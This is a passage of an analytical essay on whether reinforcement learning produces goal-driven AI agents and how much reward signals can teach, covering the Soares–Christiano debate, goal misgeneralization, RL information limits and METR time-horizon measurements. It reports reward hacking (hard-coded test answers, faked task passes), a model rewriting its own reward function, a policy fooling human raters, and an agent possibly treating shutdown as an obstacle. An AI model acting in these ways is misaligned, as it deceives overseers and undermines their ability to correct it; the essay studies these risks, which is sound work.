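Pretraining also differs from RL in a way that bears on goals. During pretraining, the next word always comes from the training document, whatever the model predicted. If the document is a detective story, the model can't make the rest easier to predict by having the detective solve the case on the second page, so it gains nothing by trying to steer the story. The training calculation also treats all the earlier words as fixed. A system trained only this way is *consequence-blind*, because nothing in its training favours an output for what it leads to.

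A consequence-blind model can still portray a character who plans. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) describe pretrained models as simulators that can imitate characters with any goals without sharing those goals. If the model writes an adventure story, it gives the hero enemies because adventure stories have them, even though this is bad for the hero. They see two main ways such a model could produce agents. A simulated character could be capable enough to matter, or developers could turn the model into an agent by fine-tuning it with RL.

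This would explain why early language models seemed knowledgeable but passive. It also suggests that the passivity won't last, and some AI safety writers expect RL on long tasks to gradually remove it. In RL, an action gets credit for its later results. If a model spends its first ten minutes working out how a program is organised, and this helps it fix a bug an hour later, training makes that kind of preparation more likely. The effect should grow with the share of training spent on RL and the length of the tasks. Variety should matter too, because a model whose RL tasks were all bug fixes might learn to pursue outcomes only in code.

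People who make this argument also give reasons to expect a delay. Pretraining comes first and seems to shape the network more strongly than RL does. Much of what it instils, such as a friendly manner, doesn't interfere with solving mathematics problems, so RL creates little pressure to remove it. Byrnes also expects RL with verifiable rewards to increase the share of ruthless behaviour in language models, because it selects for success by any means that work. His evidence is part theory and part reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. Those reports are suggestive, but users can't see what caused the difference.

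The argument is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility of goals, but it is weaker as a prediction that they will form. It shows that consequence-blindness, one reason for not expecting goals, applies to pretraining but not to RL. However, the RL training step takes consequences into account, while the trained policy may or may not do so. An update can strengthen ten minutes of preparation as a habit ("read the files first") or as a choice made for the sake of fixing the bug. Only a policy that had learned the second would skip the files when reading them is a waste of time.

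### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks there is little reason for that doubt when an AI can do long tasks. In 2023 some people were asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would admit that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares replied, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

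Soares uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say it did if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long real-world tasks involve repeated surprises, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would rarely finish. Soares therefore finds it almost tautological that any system that reliably finishes such tasks must keep returning to the same target.

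He adds that the target may not be the one the designers intended. People acted as if they wanted many descendants until they invented birth control, which showed that they had wanted other things that used to lead to having descendants. A system that is good at getting around obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in the comments on the essay that this relies on two meanings of "want". Suppose someone asks a system which action would produce the most X, and it gives good answers that adapt to each new obstacle. In Soares's sense, the system wants X. But the same person can ask about Y next, and the system will work just as well towards Y. The goal came from the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt controls the goal. The usual arguments about AI risk need a system with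 goals that people can't control, and Christiano thinks Soares's definition makes it look as if Soares had established that the system has such goals.

Soares had already partly answered this elsewhere. He argued that nobody can fully plan a research project in advance, because the right next experiment depends on earlier results, so a good adviser has to do much of the reasoning an agent would do. Another commenter thought people could simply ask the system again after each result. The system would then complete a long project without having a goal that lasts longer than one answer, much as a company can pursue a plan for decades that none of its employees cares about.

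Soares says a chess program wants checkmate in a limited sense, because it gets there however its opponent plays. A critic replied that the program does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board, because nothing in it represents the room where the game is being played. Both descriptions can be true, since the program's goal covers only positions on a board. The disagreement is about whether a system that runs long projects could have such a narrow goal, and it is hard to see how it could when a project involves suppliers, colleagues and broken equipment.

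One sceptic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He also thought that AI could do such long tasks without general goal-directedness. Other commenters pointed out that the disagreement was about this second claim, which he hadn't said how to measure. Writing a novel is also a fairly weak test of Soares's claim because, although the task is long, the writer faces no obstacles outside the text.

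Soares has to show much less to argue that RL can produce highly agentic systems than to argue that such systems are dangerous, because the working definition doesn't depend on where the goal came from. A system that works on a prompt from Monday to Friday despite setbacks meets the definition, even if it would have worked just as hard on a different prompt. Christiano's objection doesn't change that, though it is good news about control. If the company comparison is right, however, the agent may be the model together with its scaffold, and testing the model alone would miss it.

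A reviewer of Soares's essay listed three ways that success at long tasks might not lead to disaster. An AI could want both to finish its task and to behave with integrity, and choose integrity when the two conflict. Developers could shape the AI's wants so that it never finds turning against people attractive. Or people could decline to build AI that completes long tasks by itself, for example by keeping a human in the loop. Only the third, a social limit, would keep highly agentic AI from existing.

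### What trained systems have done

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a definition of a goal that refers to what happens inside the network. A policy plans towards an internal goal if it meets three conditions:

- it represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence
- it represents predictions of which actions would lead to which outcomes
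- it consistently uses both to choose actions that it expects to lead to the outcomes it favours

They call it an important open question how far existing RL policies do this.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from small game worlds. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Training had more boxes than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the agent was tested with more keys than boxes, it kept skilfully collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent stayed competent in the new setting but pursued something other than what its designers intended.

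The experiment fits Turner's account well, because training that rewarded opening boxes produced a tendency to collect keys. It is weaker evidence that collecting keys was the agent's goal, since a habit of moving towards any visible key would earn full reward in training and produce the same behaviour in the test. To separate the two, the researchers could have blocked the usual routes to the keys, or made the agent first do something it had never needed to do. An agent with the goal might still reach the keys, while one with only the habit would probably fail. The same doubt applies to the small OpenAI model that sometimes fetched a useless key in its maze.

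Habit explains another early result even more easily. In 2017 researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, where it seemed to be holding the ball, and the people watching gave it high scores. Their approval made the policy more likely to choose that position, just as reward made recharging more likely in the two-action example. Nothing suggests that the policy represented the people or meant to fool them.

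Evidence from inside networks is harder to explain as habit. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to play Capture the Flag in a first-person shooter and found single neurons in it that signalled important events, such as an opponent taking the team's flag. A later team found that AlphaZero had learned many concepts that human chess players use, including king safety. These results support the first of the three conditions but not the other two, since an internal signal that the flag is gone can also trigger a habit.

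Guez and colleagues (2019) came closer to the second condition. According to Ngo and colleagues, the trained networks in that study showed signs of planning that nobody had built in, and this planning carried over to problems harder than those in training. Other teams found representations that navigating agents used to plan routes, including in unfamiliar places. A network that had learned only a list of reactions to easy problems should fail on harder ones, so these results count against the view that RL can only produce habits. But the worlds were small, and the networks learned only from training in them. The results don't show how much planning RL adds to a language model already trained on text about planning.

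Evidence about reward-seeking in language models is more direct but also more ambiguous. Coding models often cheat by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making it work. People call this reward hacking, and some took it as proof that Turner was wrong. He replied that faking a test result shows that a model has found an unintended way to do well, not that it cares about the reward itself. Redwood Research similarly distinguishes rote tricks like this from motives that aim at reward.

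Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, a low rate for a system that supposedly wants reward above everything else. But the model may have learned not to tamper, or may not have noticed the opportunity. The experiment also tested only one way of pursuing reward. A model that did honest work for the sake of reward would look the same as one that cared about the work.

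Turner has become less confident since 2022 for another reason. He had argued, in part, that a system would learn to care about other things before it had any concept of reward. But a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before RL begins, so RL could strengthen thoughts about seeking reward from the first update. Turner no longer endorses that part of his argument, though he still doesn't expect ordinary RL alone to turn a model into a reward optimizer.

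Redwood Research gives a reason why training on reward might make a model seek reward. If a model trains on both mazes and sonnets, its tricks for mazes get stronger only when it works on mazes, while a tendency to work out what will score well gets stronger on both. More varied training therefore gives the general tendency a greater advantage. Turner had noticed this too, but pointed out that varied training equally favours a model that simply does each task. Redwood sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, but doesn't claim that it is bound to arise.

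A model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether it is aiming at reward. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be aiming at reward, but it may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training texts. Redwood proposes what it calls an honest test. Developers would give the model real control over its own training inside a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that aimed only at its current reward should take the offer, whereas one with a habit of cheating on coding tests would have no particular reason to. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a reward-seeker might well suspect that its developers would stop the test and train the behaviour away.

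## Estimating how much a reward signal can teach

Even if training on reward can create goals, it might teach so slowly that producing a highly agentic system with it would be too expensive. This is the most serious technical argument for expecting RL to fall short. A reward at the end of a task carries very little information, and the longer the task, the more work the system must do to get it.

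### At most one bit per attempt

RL researchers call one complete attempt at a task an *episode*. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the system passes with probability p. In information theory, an outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so rarer outcomes are more informative. Weighting a pass and a fail by how often each happens gives the average information per episode:

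H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, both outcomes carry one bit, so the average is 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred episodes, and a fail carries about 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits. The formula doesn't include episode length, so a pass after a million words of work carries no more information than a pass after ten. This limit applies in principle to any pass-or-fail reward, because no training method can extract more information from a reward than it contains.

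In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining. A language model picks each token from 50,000 to 100,000 options, so learning the right one supplies at most about 16 bits. Late in pretraining the figure is nearer 3 bits, because the model can already guess much of the text. Ord estimates that an RL episode for the first reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens. He guesses a million tokens for tasks that OpenAI's o3 could complete half the time, which took people about an hour and a half. The reward would then supply at most one bit, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would supply about three million.

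Ord notes that this bound is an upper limit, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He adds that bits differ in value. Some of the information in pretraining is trivial, such as the exact wording of hastily written comments on discussion boards, while information about whether a task succeeded nearly always matters.

The main reply is that a pretrained model may need only a few bits from the reward signal. Choosing one of a thousand methods that a model already knows takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 200 steps, using 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem. The model's mathematics scores rose, even though pass-or-fail rewards on those roughly 1.6 million answers could have supplied at most about 1.6 million bits, or 200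 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

Engineers already use this. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* contrasts a terabit of model weights with the gigabit or megabit of data in later training, and describes a method that trains only a small add-on to the network. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm with a research lab, aims to compress the result of RL to a few kilobytes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) recounts first agreeing with Ord's reasoning, then having to explain why RL on language models kept succeeding.

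The reply works only for knowledge the model already has. A system that had to learn chemistry from passes and fails would need an enormous number of them. Ord suspects that RL's inefficiency will make models very good at what developers train them on, with less improvement elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's Atari program, where training on one game usually made another harder to learn. Since a highly agentic system has to cope with unfamiliar settings, this narrowness would matter more than slow learning in any one field.

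### Finding a first success

A system can't learn much from success until it has succeeded at least once. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the system gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 tries. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds about once in three tries. By the formula above, the reward provides about 0.0004 bits per episode in the first case and 0.95 in the second. A fairly small improvement in the underlying model can therefore raise the information in each reward from almost nothing to close to the maximum of one bit.

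Common methods make the first case worse. DeepSeek's method scores each answer against others to the same question, so if every answer in a group fails, there is nothing to reinforce. With 16 answers per group and a 1% success rate, 85% of groups contain no success. At a success rate of one in 38,000, only about one group in 2,400 contains any. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training went better when the researchers dropped groups with identical results, and also when they stopped using problems the model solved at least 90% of the time.

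The arithmetic assumes that the system can't recover from mistakes. If it gets 90% of steps right but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate per step is 99%. The ability to check its own work, which we want in an agent anyway, can therefore make long tasks trainable.

Developers can also start with shorter tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about once in three tries, about as often as it would complete a 100-step task at 99% per step. Training on ten-step tasks until errors fall tenfold makes 100-step tasks practical, and another tenfold fall does the same for 1,000-step tasks. This *curriculum* avoids the astronomical odds, but each stage requires a large gain in reliability. It also works only if the short tasks teach the skills that long ones require. A system that has only fixed single bugs may not have learned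 how to decide what a program should do.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested what happens when a model starts with no successes. They adapted a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the pattern on a coloured tape. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming language for it, so the model couldn't have read the solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none, even with 128 tries at each, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward brought no improvement.

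Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests that its program passed. With ten tests, this reward has 11 possible values and can carry up to about 3.5 bits. The model began to learn, but progress soon stopped with almost no program passing every test. They used this stage as a warm-up and switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles, so an experiment stopped at step 400 would have appeared to show a technical limit. The success rate then jumped to nearly 100%, including on puzzles held back from training.

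Programming suits this approach because tests can easily provide partial scores. Sun and colleagues note that grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument is expensive and hard to do at scale. Partial scores also bring back the problem in Sutton and Barto's chess example, where a program learns to take pieces instead of winning. In theory, a reward with 32 bits of precision could carry 32 bits of information, but in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

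The supply of practice tasks is easier to increase. Sun and colleagues used templates to generate puzzles at chosen levels of difficulty. For competitive programming, they took a handful of problems that needed the same algorithm and had a language model rewrite the story around each one. They kept a new version only if a simple, slow solution passed all its tests. This gave them about 500 problems in each of five families. Such tasks should keep getting easier to produce, but only in fields where a program can check the result.

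### Dividing the credit

Suppose a coding agent makes an excellent decision in its first minute, works for three hours and fails because of a typo at the end, so its reward is zero. Cui and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's method gives every token in an answer the same score. Training therefore makes the excellent decision less likely along with the typo. If the agent succeeds, training also reinforces every pointless detour it took. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit is called *credit assignment*.

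With enough episodes these mistakes average out, because good decisions appear more often in successful episodes. But longer tasks need more episodes. Suppose a good opening decision adds one point to the final score, and each step also adds or removes about one point by chance. Chance then shifts the score by about 10 points over 100 steps and about 100 points over 10,000 steps, because the typical size of a sum of independent variations grows with the square root of their number. Detecting the same one-point effect requires a number of episodes that grows with the square of the noise. A task 100 times as long needs about 100 times as many episodes, each 100 times as long, so the total number of steps is about 10,000 times as large.

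This drawback comes from giving every step the same credit. An older alternative trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the chance of success partway through. If the estimate rises from 40% to 70% when the agent finds the bug, that step gets credit for the increase even if the agent later fails. DeepSeek's method leaves out the critic to save memory. The bound on bits still applies with a critic, since the critic has to learn from the same passes and fails, but it can combine what many episodes show about similar situations.

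AlphaZero learned from a much richer signal than one result per game. At each move, it searched ahead through possible continuations and trained its network to favor the moves that the search rated highly. The search required a perfect simulator of the game, and an agent negotiating with suppliers has no such simulator for its task.

Other methods try to make long tasks easier to manage. Cui and colleagues describe an RL method that trains an agent to work with a constant amount of memory over many turns, instead of keeping its entire history. They also describe research in which agents did worse on long tasks when they planned before every action, but never planning limited their performance. A framework built on that finding lets the agent decide when planning is worth the computation. Such methods may reduce the number of decisions a reward has to be divided among, but they don't provide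 a reward any sooner.

### What more computing power buys

If each episode teaches little, developers can run more of them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3 to estimate how far this can go. On a competition mathematics exam, 100 times as much RL training raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much computation when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, matching the second gain would take 10,000 times as much RL training. Ord estimates that a gain like that between successive GPT generations would take about a million times as much.

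Early increases in RL were cheap because RL began as a tiny part of the total training cost. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal costs in July 2025. Ord thought that other companies could afford one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which growth would no longer be cheap.

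The research organisation Epoch AI disputes the strength of this evidence in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its original chart, and the slopes come from a few points. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably made RL more efficient since o3. Ord also warned that the gains from RL depend on long and expensive reasoning, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It cautions that this fall may partly reflect small models doing better on benchmarks than in real use. Ord's million-fold figure is therefore a rough projection of what RL cost in 2025 rather than a law.

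Khatri and colleagues had better data, from more than 400,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They fitted this curve to the share of new problems that a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, C is the computation used for RL and A is the ceiling. Cₘ is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to a value they fitted for their own method, using 2Cₘ achieves 80% of the possible gain and 10Cₘ achieves 99%. In their largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the score at 100,000.

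Each curve's ceiling applies to one model, method and set of problems, not to RL in general. The score is a percentage, so every curve had to level off somewhere. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's best score with a sixth as much RL training. The experiments covered mathematics and some coding, and Khatri and colleagues left agent tasks for later work. Their results show that more of the same training eventually stops helping, which is a good reason for developers to change the model or the tasks.

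It is also hard to predict where performance will level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training, one that levels off and one that keeps rising, and both fitted almost equally well. When they extended the training to 350 steps, a model trained only on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while a model trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions held up for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning. An agent's skills are closer to coding and planning, so no one can yet predict their limit from a training curve.

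### New abilities or better use of old ones

RL might also run out of things to teach if it can only make a model choose more reliably among solutions the model could already produce. In that case, pretraining sets the limit on what the resulting agent can do.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Models trained with RL did better than their base models with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 tries. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found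 that few were lucky guesses. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they already had, but that the models had lost some of the rarer ones.

A small experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports this. It used 29 school mathematics problems that a model failed before RL and solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. But in the same paper, another 2,000 steps of training after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from about 30% to 41%, which the researchers attribute to better reasoning.

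ProRL argued in 2025 that longer RL does add abilities. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, found solution strategies that the base model lacked. The gains in coverage came on tasks where the base model did poorly, including puzzles with shapes made of letters. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles are cleaner evidence, because the answers couldn't have been in the training text and the model failed every time before RL. But no finite number of failures can prove that a model's chance of success is zero.

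Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. After RL on mathematics, it solved more problems on an exam with one try but fewer with 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the base model rarely got right, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries. Adding some coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. So neither result in the dispute holds for RL in general.

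They also compared how the models solved problems. The trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from the base model's 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers took an approach that didn't appear in 16 answers from the base model. In one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16. Sixteen answers are too few to show that an approach is new, since the base model might have used it in the next fifty. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that RL can increase the number of problems a model solves in a fixed number of tries just by making rare, correct approaches more common.

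New strategies can also come from outside the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to make the new patterns reliable. This raised scores in three model families, both with one try per problem and with 256. The teacher supplied much of what was new, so we can't conclude much from the result about what reward can do alone, but it does show that developers can use outside guidance to get past the base model's limits.

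For long tasks, the difference between sharpening an ability and adding one matters less than it seems. In the 100-step example, suppose RL only raises the success rate at each step from 90% to 99%. Every step was already well within the model's ability, so this is pure sharpening. But the original model would have about a 3% chance of completing the whole task even once in 1,024 tries, whereas the trained model would complete it about once in three tries. Epoch AI similarly observes that, in real models, scaling up RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of extra computation.

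Sharpening makes the steps a model already takes more reliable, but it won't supply a step the model never takes. If an engineering project depends on an idea the model has almost no chance of producing, the model won't complete it even if it gets everything else right. Sun and colleagues found something similar when models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. Trained models coped with harder versions and with combinations of skills they had learned separately, but still failed when the problem needed an unconventional approach. An agent with that weakness could do a lot of long, ordinary work without being able to do original research.

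### Goals that are slow or costly to check

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Many of the goals people would give a highly agentic system take much longer to check. A business plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and a medical treatment may take longer. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord cites the technology writer Steve Newman, who warned that a model trained on month-long projects would learn very slowly because each project would supply only one bit of information.

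A developer running 10,000 month-long projects at a time would need more than 13 years to get as many results as Cheng and colleagues got from mathematics problems. Running a million at a time would cut this to under two months, but the developer would have to find a million real projects. In principle, the delay is unavoidable only when a project depends on a slow process in the world, such as a patient's recovery, which faster chips won't shorten. An agent may take only a few hours to write a program that takes a person a month, so a developer can collect results from such tasks by buying more computing power.

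Other results arrive quickly but take a long time to judge. If an expert needed a day to assess each research plan, assessing 1.6 million of them would take over 7,000 years of full-time work. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, which is much faster. But RL then strengthens whatever the judge scores highly, just as it did with the claw that only seemed to be holding the ball. Better judges would reduce this problem and may make reliable assessment faster, but they would still have to recognise a good research plan to reward it.

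Developers could instead train agents on tasks that are easy to check and hope that the skills carry over. Some habits, such as testing an assumption before relying on it, should help with almost any project, but the evidence for transfer is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent trained to fix software will also be good at managing a laboratory.

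This matters more when the agent still has a lot to learn. If it has to discover how to manage a laboratory from the results of whole projects, it will need far more projects than anyone can run. If pretraining and shorter tasks have already taught it most of the job, a few hundred bits might be enough, and a large company could collect those from projects already under way. Nobody has measured how many bits such an agent would still need for this kind of work.

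## Reading the evidence on long tasks

If rewards provided too little information for agents to learn long tasks, the agents that companies have already trained with them should fail at such tasks. METR, a nonprofit, tests this by estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its results are the strongest evidence that no technical limit has stopped progress so far, but readers often draw broader conclusions than the results support.

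### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR first hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

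METR then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is a model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

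The horizon measures how difficult a task is, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it. METR also counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

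Cheating can inflate an agent's measured horizon. Suppose an agent really completes four out of ten eight-hour tasks and fakes a pass on two more. If the evaluators count the fakes, its success rate is 60% and its horizon appears to be longer than eight hours. If they don't, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter than eight hours. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of reward hacking in the runs, and human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it also changed or removed some that were flawed or easy to hack.

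### The series up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Using its expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The figures below come mainly from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took it from METR's data file in October.

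| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

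The last two values are very uncertain because the models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure. METR can only find where an agent's ability ends by using tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to show how much further it could go. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that human completion times are more often guesses for the longest tasks than for shorter ones.

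Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still called the new suite nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Results at these lengths also depend more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. We therefore can't tell from this series whether progress sped up in early 2026.

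On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from a report in The Information, so they are third-hand. The human times for the added tasks are also estimates.

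The overall growth doesn't depend on the disputed values. Even at the low end of its interval, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than 600 times as long as GPT-3.5's. METR's series doesn't show how much of this growth came from RL and how much from better pretraining or scaffolds. But if RL had a limit that mattered for the whole system, that limit hadn't kept the system to short tasks.

### Whether small errors stop long tasks

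A common argument for a technical limit is that a long task gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake, so even a small error rate must eventually stop it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made this precise. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the share of radioactive atoms that haven't yet decayed:

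S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, so its success rate is 80% on tasks of length t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). Its 80% horizon should therefore have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

The agent's 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on it for half-hour tasks. But the result also counts against the argument that small errors must stop long tasks. If the failure rate were constant over time, the agent would succeed at a 289-minute task only about 9% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10.7, since the task is 10.7 times as long). It succeeded about half the time, so extrapolating from its failures on short tasks greatly underestimates how well it does on long ones.

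Earlier models show a smaller gap in the same direction. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures for GPT-5 (a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25) and o3 (92 and 20). Ord's model predicts 80% horizons of about 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 30 for o3. A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* argued that much of the larger gap for Claude Opus 4.5 could be chance, and that there was only weak evidence of the two horizons moving apart. The commenter may be right about the trend, but Ord's model predicted too high an 80% horizon for all three AI models. These aren't three independent tests, because the AI models took largely the same tasks.

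In 2026 Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Other researchers had fitted a curve that allows for this, and found that success falls off even more gradually with task length for people than for the best models. By one such fit, people with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 28 minutes. So a wide gap between the two horizons isn't unique to AI.

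*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Ord's new conclusion doesn't follow either, because METR's curve mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours for some agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. On 30-minute tasks, the agent completes about 97% of the easy ones and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. On five-hour tasks, it completes 71% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 35% overall. The average falls quickly and then slowly, as if the agent became more reliable while it worked, although its failure rate stays constant during each task.

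METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. So a 50% success rate at a given task length mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and much less a build-up of random slips.

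Zhao uses the repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour version of it, since squaring 2^(−t/h) gives 2^(−2t/h). The equally likely single task would be longer than two hours if the rate falls during a task, and shorter if it rises. For the five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao found that it was less than twice as long, which is consistent with a rising rate. With the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, but there was no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model.

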